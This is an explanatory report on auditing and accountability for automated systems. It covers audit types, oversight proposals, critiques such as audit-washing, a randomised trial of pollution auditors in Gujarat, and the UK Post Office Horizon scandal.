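# AI auditing and accountability: why automated systems need oversight, and whether the argument holds for scientific data

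## What an audit of an automated system is

An audit of an automated system is a structured examination of the system, or of the organisation behind it, against a stated standard, ending in a finding that other people can rely on. An "automated system" here is any software whose output people act on as a decision, a score or a record, whether the software derived its rules from examples (machine learning) or a programmer wrote them. Examples include a program that ranks job applicants and a script that rejects malformed files at a scientific database. The auditee is the organisation whose system or practice the auditor examines.

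Auditing is older than software. Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 required company directors to give investors audited accounts, and workplace safety audits also date back to the 19th century. Researchers began to write about "auditing algorithms" around 2014. Accounting firms, standards bodies and legislators have since taken up the idea, but they do not all mean the same thing by it.

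### Trust and accountability

Trust is a willingness to rely on a person or system without checking every result. Trustworthiness is the quality that makes such reliance sensible. People can trust a faulty system for years or distrust a sound one. A good audit brings trust closer to trustworthiness, which sometimes means lowering trust. A bad audit raises trust without making the system more trustworthy. Critics use the term "audit-washing" for deliberately using an audit to gain legitimacy without real scrutiny.

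In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, a professional tribunal or a single superior. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum may question the actor and judge the answer, and the actor may face consequences. Scholars disagree about whether the definition needs consequences. Bovens includes them because, he argues, the possibility of sanctions distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. His wording is broad enough to cover rewards as well as ombudsmen, who often cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress.

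A financial audit shows how auditing fits into this relation. Shareholders own a company, and directors run it. Once a year the directors publish accounts. An accounting firm compares the accounts with invoices, contracts and bank statements, measures them against accounting rules, and signs an opinion on whether they are sound. Shareholders, not the auditor, then hold the directors to account when they read the opinion, question the directors at the annual meeting and vote on whether to keep them. A regulator can also do so by opening a case. The auditor gives the forum information it could hardly gather for itself, but has no power to dismiss anyone. Bovens describes public audit offices in the same way. They expose waste and propose improvements, but usually cannot enforce them. Parliament has to put pressure on the minister, who in turn can press the heads of the agencies. Without such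 a forum, the auditee can ignore the audit's findings.

When software is used to carry out an action, the actor is still a person or an organisation. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, point out that an algorithm is neither a moral nor a legal agent, so those who design and deploy it have to be accountable. Outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what to an organisation's conduct, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. With an automated system, the contributors may include the people who collected the data, the vendor who built the software, the agency that bought it and the official who acted on its output. A forum can avoid this problem by treating the organisation as a single actor, or by making the person at the top answer for everyone. Judging each individual by their own contribution is fairer but takes far more investigation.

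### The forms of audit

Audits differ in who conducts them, what they examine, what the auditor may see and when they take place.

*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) strictly defines three kinds of audit by who conducts them. In a first-party audit, the organisation examines itself. In a second-party audit, a contractor does the work, such as one of the big accounting firms. In a third-party audit, the work is done by an independent organisation that has no contract with the developer, and the paper says researchers and civil society groups should be among those conducting these audits. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) adds that regulators, investigative journalists and specialised law firms already do some of this work.

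Some writers define "third-party" more broadly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models, uses the term for any auditor outside the company, including one that the company pays. It recommends that auditors disclose such payments and urges work on other ways of funding them. The stricter definition is preferable because it makes clear whether the auditee pays the auditor. In this report, a third-party auditor is therefore independent of the auditee, and a contractor paid by the auditee conducts a second-party audit, whatever it calls itself. An ordinary financial audit is also a second-party audit under this definition, since the company pays the firm that checks its books. It is still credible because the law sets the auditor's duties and, in the United States, a separate body, the Public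 Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects and disciplines audit firms.

An audit may examine an organisation's governance, including who can approve a release, which tests the rules require and what happens when a test goes badly. It may instead examine the model or program itself, including its error rates and weaknesses, or how the system is used and how it affects people. A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others. Raji and colleagues note that the same image-recognition algorithm carries very different risks when people use it to find cats than when they use it to find tumours. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to judge a whole system or company from a part examined in isolation.

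Access is what the auditor is allowed to see. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the inside, such as samples of internal logs. White-box access covers everything, including the training data and the weights, which are the numbers a model has learned. An auditor may also need to examine the organisation through minutes, incident reports and interviews with staff. More independent auditors tend to have less access. Employees can see a great deal but have a stake in the result, while outsiders have less of a stake but often get only the outputs, because companies protect their models and data as trade secrets.

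Even full access is of little use if nobody kept records. Auditability refers to the records and design features that make an audit possible, including documentation, logs and data that an auditor can trace to their origin. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes it from transparency, the availability of information about a system, and from explainability, whether people can understand how the system reaches its outputs. A model whose inner workings nobody can explain may still be auditable if its owner kept the training data, the test results and a log of each decision, whereas without a record of what it did, even a short program that anyone could read is hard to audit afterwards.

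An audit can take place before release, at fixed intervals, continuously, or after an incident. Raji and colleagues observe that outside audits tend to come after release, when the system has already affected people, whereas an internal audit can still stop a launch. Brundage and colleagues would base the timing on what is examined: periodic deep reviews for governance and safety culture, a new review after a major release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring for whatever changes daily. They also want each finding to include the conditions under which it lapses, since a model can change within days of the audit. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* places accountability after the event, as Bovens does, but allows that a forum may monitor the actor's conduct as it happens. An audit before release is therefore mainly prevention, and it serves accountability when somebody later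 asks why the organisation went ahead.

All of these choices affect assurance, the degree of confidence that an audit finding justifies. Accountants distinguish "limited" assurance from the stronger "reasonable" assurance, and Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four levels for AI companies. A brief audit that relies on the auditee's own statements may catch honest mistakes but is likely to miss fraud. The public often assumes it would catch both. Auditors use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what people believe an audit guarantees and the narrower job the auditor took on.

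### Narrow and broad audits, and three kinds of standard

Verma and colleagues take much of their account of AI auditing from the researcher Mökander, who defines it by its function and its method. Auditing functions as a governance mechanism, which a regulator might use to check compliance, a company to find its own risks, or a customer to choose a supplier. Its method is a structured process that compares an entity's past or present behaviour with standards fixed in advance.

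Mökander also separates a narrow sense of the term from a broad one. In a narrow audit, the auditor tests the system from outside by feeding it many inputs and drawing inferences from the pattern of outputs. The method comes from the audit study in social science, a field experiment in which researchers vary one trait and watch how people respond. In a well-known 2004 study, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés under white-sounding and black-sounding names, and the white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks. A narrow audit doesn't need the auditee's permission. A broad audit examines how the organisation assembles its data, trains its staff, tests its software and monitors it after release, and for most of that the auditor needs cooperation. If a recruitment tool gives women lower scores, a narrow audit can establish that it does, but it takes a broad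 audit to trace the scores to a skewed set of training examples and to the missing test that would have caught the skew. The two kinds of audit work well together, though researchers have mostly pursued them separately.

He also divides audits by the standard they apply. Technical audits measure a system against specifications for accuracy, robustness or safety. Legal audits check whether its design and use comply with the law, for instance on privacy or discrimination. Ethical audits assess what the organisation ought to do beyond the law, using voluntary principles that are either its own or from a body such as the OECD. In practice these types overlap, since an auditor who suspects unlawful discrimination needs technical measurements to prove it. Ethical audits may be collaborative, with auditor and company working together to provide assurance, or adversarial, with outsiders trying to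 expose harm. One weakness of a collaborative audit against the company's own principles is that the company has chosen the standard it must meet.

### An internal audit, stage by stage

Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, describe in detail how a company might audit its own system before launch. They draw on practices from aerospace, medical devices and finance, and illustrate the method with an imaginary consultancy with two clients. One runs photo booths and wants a camera that takes a picture when it detects a smile. The other wants a tool for child abuse screening. Auditors check both systems against the consultancy's own principles of transparency, fairness, safety, responsibility and privacy.

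In the *scoping* stage, the auditors read the product plan, list the intended uses, look at similar systems elsewhere and write an ethical review based partly on an assessment of the likely social impact. They do little with the system itself. The worst outcome for the photo booth is an annoyed or excluded customer, while for the screening tool it is the death of a child or a family that the authorities separate without cause.

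In *mapping*, the auditors establish who built what and how the parts fit together, partly by interviewing the engineers. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering technique that lists the ways a design could fail and the consequences of each. False alarms from the screening tool would overwhelm staff and could break up families that might have recovered, and missed cases would leave children in danger. The smile detector would work badly for people with autism and for people from cultures with different norms about smiling in formal settings.

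In the third stage, *artifact collection*, auditors use a checklist to gather artifacts, the documents that development should have produced. These include a model card, which summarises how a model was developed, what it is for and how well it performs for different groups, and a datasheet, which gives similar information about a dataset. If a document is missing, auditors can write it themselves or make the product team write it. The smile detector's datasheet shows that about 78% of the faces in the dataset belong to people aged 45 or younger.

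During *testing*, the auditors try to make the system fail, starting with the failures that the earlier analysis ranked highest. They might show the smile detector images designed to confuse it. They might give the screening tool invented profiles that vary in details correlated with race or poverty, to see whether the model has learned those associations. The auditors then grade each risk as high, mid or low based on its likelihood and severity.

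In the *reflection* stage, the auditors compare the results with the principles, agree on remedies with the engineers, and file a report with the supporting record. The photo-booth company might retrain its model on more varied faces and ask customers for permission before the camera uses the model. The screening project might stall, or the consultancy might cancel it.

Because both clients are invented, the paper shows that the procedure is workable in principle but offers no evidence that it catches harms in practice. Raji and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. Nobody has settled how similar a system's performance must be across groups for it to pass an audit. Internal auditors also share their employer's interests, and an audit can become reputation management. The paper cites a good record for internal audits in aviation, finance and pharmaceuticals, but in those industries they are one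 part of a larger system of required checks.

### Neighbouring practices

Several activities resemble audits, and companies sometimes present them as audits. An evaluation measures a property of a system, such as how often a model gives the correct diagnosis. Brundage and colleagues reserve "verification" for confirming that a particular claim is true. An auditor may use both, but also judges the system against a standard and reports a finding that others can rely on. The boundary is not sharp. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the lowest level on their scale, a few weeks of testing with limited access, would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields.

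An impact assessment is a forecast of how a system might affect people's lives, health or rights. It can form part of an audit, as in the scoping stage above, but on its own it has not yet been compared with what happened.

A transparency report contains what an organisation chooses to publish about itself. AI companies issue such reports, called "system cards", with new models. These give an auditor claims to check, but they are not accountability in Bovens's sense, because publication does not oblige any particular forum to read the document, ask questions and judge the answers.

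In human review of single decisions, a person checks one output before or after it takes effect, as when a caseworker confirms a fraud alert. The reviewer may well correct an error in that case. But if a system flags one neighbourhood at three times the rate of another, each alert can look reasonable by itself, and only someone who examines many cases together will see the difference. An auditor can also examine the review process, including how often caseworkers disagree with the software.

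### Scientific data infrastructure

Scientific data infrastructure consists of the repositories, databases, software and standards that researchers use to store, check, label and reuse data. A repository is an organisation or service that stores datasets and makes them available. A stored dataset's value depends largely on its provenance, the record of where the data came from, who collected them and what anyone has done to them since.

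Automation enters at several points:

- **Ingest.** Software receives a deposited file, reads its description, converts its format and assigns an identifier. A mistake here can cut the data off from their provenance.
- **Quality checks.** Programs look for impossible values, missing fields and duplicates. This is validation, the checking of a single record or dataset against evidence and known constraints.
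- **Labelling.** A rule or a trained model attaches a category to a record, such as the probable function of a protein or the disease visible in a scan. Later users may take the label for an observation.
- **Prediction.** A model supplies a value that nobody measured, and the database stores it, ideally with a mark that separates it from measured ones.
- **Search.** A ranking program determines which datasets a researcher sees first, and so affects which ones other scientists reuse.

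All of these outputs meet the definition of an automated system's output, since researchers act on them as records. Validation is still a different job from audit. A validation program can reject a patient age of 240, while an auditor of the same database would ask whether the program runs on every deposit, what kinds of error it misses, and who must correct a record after someone reports a fault. Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that an organisation meets a standard. It applies to the repository, so a certified repository can still hold a dataset full of mistakes.

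## The argument for oversight institutions and the objections to it

The organisation that runs an automated system, its operator, usually knows far more about the system's faults than anyone else. Many researchers argue that the public should not have to rely on the operator's own account, and that an outside institution should have the power to inspect the system and require corrections. Their argument has four premises.

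### The premises

1. *Opacity: outsiders cannot see how the system works.* The law professor Frank Pasquale makes this case in *The Black Box Society* (2015), a book about credit scores, search engines and finance. Some of these systems are hard for anyone to follow, but Pasquale is more concerned with secrecy. Companies lock their methods away, use trade secret law and confidentiality agreements to keep insiders quiet, and bury what they do release in detail. Someone whom a bank turns down for a loan can't tell whether the score behind the decision used the wrong data. Opacity may matter less in science, where some philosophers hold that researchers can trust a computation nobody can follow if it has proved reliable.

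2. *Unequal knowledge: the operator knows more than the people affected, and gains from silence.* An operator can compare thousands of outcomes, while an applicant sees one. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, interviewed leading figures in AI auditing about why companies resist looking for faults. The internal audit lead at a social media company said that companies would rather not investigate their data, because they would find a problem and then have to fix it. Meredith Whittaker, then at the AI Now Institute, a research group, said that lawyers block internal audits to preserve "plausible deniability around harm". An operator may therefore be ignorant of a fault because it chose not to look. There were only ten interviews and several interviewees sold audits, so this is testimony about motives, not a measure of how common they are.

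3. *Scale: errors repeat.* The mathematician Cathy O'Neil argues in *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) that scale turns a local nuisance into a serious harm. A prejudiced manager affects the people who apply to one office. If many employers buy the same personality test, a flaw in it can shut the same person out of jobs across an industry. Scale also makes scrutiny worthwhile, since one repair to the test corrects every later result.

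4. *Powerless disclosure: publishing information does not by itself give anyone the power to act.* Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who study media and technology, list ten limits of transparency in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018). One is that transparency can be disconnected from power. If nobody can force a change, exposing bad conduct may only make the public more cynical. They also warn that people can see the inside of a system without understanding it, and that the system may change after they have looked. Publicity does sometimes work. *Outsider Oversight* credits outside investigations of algorithms with successful lawsuits, congressional hearings and product redesigns. In such cases, though, courts, legislators or public anger supplied the pressure that the information alone lacked.

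### The conclusion: independent oversight

If the premises hold, the people affected by a system need someone who can examine it on their behalf and act on the results. There should therefore be *independent oversight*, in which a body separate from the operator has access to the system, a standard to judge it by, and the power to enforce its findings with sanctions.

Raji, Xu, Honigsberg and Ho defend this conclusion in *Outsider Oversight* by comparing audit systems in finance, health care, food, transport and environmental protection. All of these systems give auditors some access to confidential information, and nearly all have specific standards. AI auditing often has neither. Raji and her co-authors consider the lack of access its most serious weakness, and describe how Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising algorithm.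 They recommend a national incident reporting system to direct auditors to products that draw repeated complaints, an oversight board to vet auditors and set rules on independence, and a register of the results of every audit, with summaries for the public or for approved readers. They prefer accreditation by a professional body to state licences, partly because licensing tends to reduce the number of practitioners. People still disagree about whether governments should license private auditors for the largest AI developers. *Outsider Oversight* covers access and disclosure much more than penalties, and leaves open whether legislation, regulation or self-regulation should bring about these changes.

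Gregory Falco and colleagues proposed a narrower scheme in *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* (2021). Independent auditors would check that the operator of a highly automated system had assessed the risks in advance, kept an audit trail of the system's operation, and complied with the law wherever the system runs. A good audit trail is a practical way to deal with opacity, because it can make a system auditable even when no one can explain how it works.

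Practice in 2022 was far from either proposal. *Who Audits the Auditors?* identified 438 people at 189 organisations whose work involved or related to AI audits, and drew on 152 survey responses. Of the respondents, 56 had taken part in an audit. Some 95% wanted the law to require audits, 53% for high-stakes systems only and 42% for all AI systems, and 82% wanted mandatory disclosure of at least the key results.

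Of the 43 auditors who answered a question about unmet needs, 65% said they lacked a commitment from the auditee to fix problems within a set time, and 53% said they lacked the power to require changes before the system went into use. Most auditors (80%) reported recommending changes that the auditee never made. No first-party auditor reported lacking the necessary data or technical access, compared with 58% of second-party and 50% of third-party auditors. Only 7% of auditors said they used a standardised framework and set of tools. Of 43 auditors asked for a link to their audit process, seven supplied documentation of any kind and four linked to results.

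Respondents' support for compulsory audits is weak evidence that audits work, since many were auditors or advocates who would welcome more audits. Most respondents also came from the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union. The reports of ignored recommendations are more informative, and suggest that sanctions were the part of independent oversight auditors most lacked.

### Objections to audits

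The premises show that somebody should be able to check and correct automated systems, but not that audits would achieve this. Audits would work only if auditors could establish the truth and their findings changed what operators do, and critics of auditing doubt both.

#### Checking the paperwork

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, wrote *The Audit Society* (1997) about the spread of audits through British public life in the 1980s and 1990s. An auditor can't watch everything that happens in a hospital or a university, so he or she examines the organisation's own controls, such as its written procedures and sign-off sheets, and leaves the work itself largely uninspected. In response, organisations arrange their activities to leave a trail that auditors can check. Sometimes the paperwork stops reflecting the real work, or staff start to pursue whatever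 the auditors count. In both cases the audit reassures people, but it is hard to say what else it has achieved, and the usual response to a scandal that reveals a failed audit is more auditing.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to assess the risks that their services create and to submit to an outside audit every year. In the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu point out that the auditor checks that the platform made a risk assessment and that its remedies are consistent with its own findings, but does not have to carry out a separate assessment. On that reading, a platform that overlooked a danger could still pass.

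Defenders of audits concede much of this. *Outsider Oversight* cites research showing that overly detailed standards can encourage auditors to tick boxes instead of using their judgement. It also cites an analysis finding that audits by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers missed several major violations, partly because managers screened the information and interviews that auditors received. Raji and her co-authors respond by asking for narrower questions about results. For example, asking whether an advertising platform breaks a particular provision of the Fair Housing Act gives an auditor something more definite to test than asking "Is there bias?"

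Software is also easier to test than a hospital, because an auditor with enough access can run it on thousands of invented cases and record what it does. This answers Power's objection well when people agree on what a correct result looks like. It helps less with audits of governance, where much of what the auditor has to examine is procedures and records.

#### Damaging trust

In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that heavy accountability can harm the trust it is supposed to restore. She was thinking mainly of professionals such as doctors, teachers and police officers. Detailed targets and reports take time away from their work and reward whatever is easiest to measure. Although the public is supposed to benefit, professionals end up answering to regulators and funders. Constant checking also shows them that they are not trusted, and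 may make them defensive. She compared such checking to pulling up plants to see how their roots are growing.

Onora O'Neill wanted to keep accountability but make it "intelligent", by giving institutions room to govern themselves and relying on independent, informed judgement of their work. Supporters of independent oversight can accept this, since they also aim to help people place trust well. They can add that testing cannot demoralise a scoring program, but her objection still applies to the people around it, including the caseworkers who use the scores and the engineers who must document every change. An audit that takes many hours of their time and finds little does some of the damage she describes.

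There is some evidence that openness can support trust in auditors. *Who Audits the Auditors?* reports a survey in which respondents named the best auditors in the field, and everyone named by more than one respondent had published at least one audit. But the respondents were specialists, and the survey did not measure whether publishing audits increases the wider public's trust.

#### Audit-washing

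Goodman and Tréhu worry that a poor audit can do more harm than no audit, because it gives the audited organization an excuse. They cite outside privacy assessments that the US Federal Trade Commission required of companies after settling cases with them. Google submitted an assessment suggesting perfect compliance for a period in which courts had ruled against several of its services. The required assessments measured a company against its own goals rather than an outside standard.

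HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates, hired Cathy O'Neil's auditing firm, ORCAA, to examine its product. According to *Outsider Oversight*, the audit covered the documentation for one of HireVue's assessments and included no independent evaluation of its data or models. HireVue then advertised the result, but anyone who wanted to read the report had to sign a confidentiality agreement. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the findings.

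Facebook's civil rights audit had a different weakness, which was that nobody could compel the company to adopt all of the auditors' proposals. Under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, Facebook commissioned the audit in 2018 from a team led by Laura Murphy, a former American Civil Liberties Union official. The 89-page final report, published in 2020, was highly critical and described some of the company's decisions about posts by President Trump as serious setbacks for civil rights. Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, replied that the company would adopt more of the proposals but not all of them. The German Marshall Fund paper accepts that the auditors were independent enough, but questions whether an audit can count as a success when its most concrete outcome is a vague promise.

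To guard against audit-washing, they propose specifying who conducts an audit, what it covers, and why and how it is done. Clear terms would let a reader see that the HireVue audit was narrow. Such terms would not have been enough in Facebook's case, where the auditors reported serious problems but the company remained free to decide how to respond.

### When the auditee pays the auditor

Cathy O'Neil told the *Who Audits the Auditors?* interviewers that she cannot demand disclosure from clients, because they "simply won't hire me". Any auditor who depends on the auditee for work faces some version of this problem. The auditor may soften a finding to keep the client, even without taking a bribe or lying outright.

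*Outsider Oversight* collects evidence of the effect from several industries. Car owners are less likely to return to emissions testing stations that fail their vehicles, so lenient stations gain business. In an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, auditors were more lenient towards factories they had inspected before. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, for consulting as well as auditing, and many people blame Andersen's fear of losing that income for its failure to stop Enron from overstating profits. However, one study found that the chance to sell other services had no effect on the quality of independent expert reports for takeover targets.

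Much of this research is observational, so it is hard to separate the effect of payment from other differences between auditors and their clients. An experiment in Gujarat, India, offers much stronger evidence.

### The Gujarat trial

For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors of industrial plants were hired and paid. Despite the title, these were second-party auditors, since the plants normally hired and paid them.

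Under the usual arrangement, which dated from 1996, each plant with a high potential for pollution had to hire an audit firm to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and send a report to the plant and the regulator. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Yet regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. At that price, auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

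The researchers studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They randomly left 240 under the usual arrangement and placed 233 under a new one with four changes:

- **Assignment.** The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, so plants could no longer shop for a lenient one.
- **Pay.** Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. It was 45,000 rupees in the first year, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
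- **Back-checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants at the same places.
- **Bonuses.** In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

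Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks at plants under the usual arrangement. For suspended particles, an air pollutant, auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. The back-checks found 19% of plants in that band and 59% over the limit. This difference rules out the explanation that plants were cleaning up just enough to comply. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

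The new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but auditors still placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new one. Better auditors joining the scheme therefore can't explain the improvement.

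Pollution also fell at plants under the new arrangement. A separate survey about six months after the last audit visits found it 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than at plants in the comparison group. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread around their average.) Most of the fall was in water pollution, and Duflo and colleagues found no statistically significant change in air pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

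The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. Plants just over the limit probably made few reductions because they had little to fear from an honest audit. The regulator ordered a power cut or threatened closure in under 10% of cases where a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, compared with over 70% where it was more than ten times the limit.

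Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package and could not isolate the effect of each. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. The researchers expect the changes to depend on one another. A higher fee without back-checks, for instance, would let auditors take the money and keep inventing readings. The trial also lasted only two years, and they acknowledge that the people doing the back-checks might eventually collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimated the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300.

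Gujarat adopted some of these changes in 2015. *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, reports that the new guidelines require random assignment of auditors and checks on their work. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* says that software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor officials can choose who audits a plant. It also says the trial cut "air and water pollutants" by 28%, which is less precise than the published finding on air, and it gives no results for the statewide scheme.

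### From pollution to AI

Every plant in the Gujarat trial was subject to audits, so the trial compared two ways of organising them and did not test audits against government inspections or no oversight. It does show that an audit system with sensible rules on paper can exist for more than a decade and still give a regulator false information, which supports Power's objection and the warnings about audit-washing. The trial also shows that the problem was not inherent in auditing, because many of the same firms became more truthful when their incentives changed.

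The result is a good reason to distrust AI audits in which the company chooses and pays the auditor, but it is weaker evidence for any particular remedy. A central fund for AI auditors would reproduce only one of the four changes, and without back-checks a careless auditor would face little risk of being caught.

Back-checks would also be harder to arrange, because AI auditors often have no equivalent of a legal pollution limit. Two auditors might disagree about which measure of fairness to use even if both were honest. AI may be easier to check in one respect, because an auditor can rerun the same tests on the same version of a program if the operator has saved a copy and allows access to it, whereas pollution varies from day to day.

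Random assignment requires many interchangeable auditors. In the first year of the trial, 42 audit firms worked at the plants, all taking the same kinds of measurements. In 2022 Rumman Chowdhury, who worked on algorithmic ethics at Twitter, estimated that there were only 10 to 20 reputable algorithm auditing firms, according to the German Marshall Fund paper. An auditor might also need months to learn how a large company's systems work. For complex settings such as financial audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year, which would spread the learning time over a longer assignment but give auditor and auditee more time to grow friendly.

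The fall in pollution is the hardest result to apply to AI auditing. The regulator in Gujarat could cut off a plant's electricity, and pollution fell mainly among the plants most likely to suffer that penalty. An independent auditor might report an AI system's faults just as honestly, but the Gujarat evidence gives little reason to expect the operator to fix them if no authority can impose a penalty.

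## The Post Office Horizon system: a court rule that trusted the computer

In 1999, the Post Office, a company owned by the British government, began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. The technology company Fujitsu supplied the software, which had no AI in it. Horizon recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. When the calculation was wrong, the Post Office blamed the people who ran the branches, and courts convicted hundreds of them of theft, fraud or false accounting. The case is an unusually clear example of trust without oversight, because the courts accepted Horizon's figures without requiring anyone to show that the system worked.

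### How a software fault became a conviction

Subpostmasters own most branches and run them as small businesses. The Post Office held them personally liable for shortfalls, when a branch had less money than Horizon showed. If a branch had £5,000 in cash and received another £2,000, but Horizon recorded the delivery twice, Horizon would then show £9,000 while the branch had £7,000. The screen would show the same £2,000 shortfall if someone had stolen the money.

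The case of Narinder Aujla shows how such a gap could lead to a criminal charge. His branch in Dudley used Capture, an accounting program the Post Office supplied before Horizon, which investigators now think was also faulty. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which sends possible miscarriages of justice back to the Court of Appeal, describes his case in *Third Post Office 'Capture' conviction referred by CCRC*. Aujla covered the first small losses with his own money. When they became too large, the Post Office helpline told him to roll them over to the following week, and each time he did, the total increased. In autumn 1996 an audit found a loss of £10,000, which he could not explain. A court convicted him of five counts of theft and sentenced him to four months in prison. After his release, the Post Office pursued him for the £10,000, and he paid it in instalments.

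Horizon put far more people in this position. Around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted because of it, according to Lloyd's Press Association report, *Post Office scandal*. The Post Office could prosecute people itself, without going through the police or the Crown Prosecution Service. It secured more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015, according to Solicitors Journal. Other bodies also brought cases, including the Department for Work and Pensions, which, with the Post Office's support, prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters for benefit fraud, according to *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) in the trade magazine Computer Weekly.

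More than 100 people had won appeals against their Post Office convictions, according to a minister's statement to the House of Lords on Westminster Brief. Parliament then passed an act in 2024 to quash the remaining convictions together. *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* reports that the government had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 claimants by 30 September 2026. There are many more claimants than defendants because thousands of subpostmasters had used their own money to cover false shortfalls.

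### Section 69 and the presumption that replaced it

Until 2000, the law in England and Wales required some proof that a computer was reliable. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a party that wanted to rely on a statement in a computer-produced document had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for believing the statement was inaccurate because of improper use of the computer. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at the relevant time, or that any fault had not affected the document's accuracy.

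In 1997 the Law Commission, the official body that recommends changes to the law, proposed repealing section 69 without replacing it, and Parliament did so in 1999. From 2000 the courts relied on a common law presumption, established by judges rather than by statute, that a computer was operating correctly. The presumption can be rebutted. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), if a defendant can show that the software may have been faulty, the party relying on it must prove that it was working.

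A defendant only has to raise a doubt, but a subpostmaster needed some evidence of a fault to do so, and the fault records belonged to the Post Office and Fujitsu. The problem of unequal knowledge was acute here because the better-informed side was also the prosecutor.

Seema Misra, a subpostmaster, argued at her trial that Horizon had caused the shortfalls at her branch. Her lawyers asked for disclosure, the process by which one side obtains relevant documents from the other. Stephen Mason, a retired barrister who co-edits a textbook on electronic evidence, says in Computer Weekly's *The cause of the Post Office Horizon scandal?* that three judges refused their requests a total of four times. Misra could not identify the fault without the records. The court convicted her of theft and sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

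Courts had long presumed that mechanical instruments were in working order, and the new rule extended that presumption to computers. Critics say this misunderstands how software fails. The barrister Paul Marshall, whose argument appears in Solicitors Journal, attributes the misunderstanding to two mistaken beliefs: that an operator will notice most computer errors, and that most of them come from what the operator typed. A stopped clock is easy to notice, but a program may handle thousands of transactions correctly and then mishandle one because a connection dropped, leaving a wrong figure that looks like all the others.

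The software specialist James Christie, whom Mason quotes, argues that the Law Commission misread its own sources, because the experts it cited wanted courts to focus on whether computer evidence was reliable. The Post Office and the Crown Prosecution Service were among the organisations that supported repeal. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who has campaigned for subpostmasters for nearly two decades, said in a House of Lords debate in February 2026 that the Post Office had asked for the change to make its prosecutions easier (Parallel Parliament, *All 2 Lord Beamish contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, 2026).

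### Checks that did not reach the software

Post Office auditors visited branches, counted the cash and stock, and compared the totals with Horizon's figures. Because these audits took Horizon's figures as correct, even a careful and honest auditor would have confirmed a false shortfall. An audit of Horizon itself would have had to compare its figures with independent records, such as receipts and bank transfers, and examine its known faults.

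According to Solicitors Journal, evidence to the public inquiry showed that the Post Office knew about some of those faults, which a subpostmaster had no way of noticing, but did not tell the people it prosecuted. Lord Arbuthnot also told the Lords that Fujitsu had an office that altered both the program and subpostmasters' balances. If Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts, the figures were not a record of the subpostmaster's actions alone, and a court needed to know that before inferring theft from them.

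The best chance of an outside check came in 2012, when the Post Office, under pressure from MPs, hired the forensic accounting firm Second Sight to investigate. In its 2013 interim report, the firm said it had so far found no system-wide problem, but disclosed that defects had affected 76 branches. The Post Office dismissed Second Sight in 2015 and ended the mediation scheme it had set up for subpostmasters' complaints, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. The Post Office could end the investigation because it was a second-party audit.

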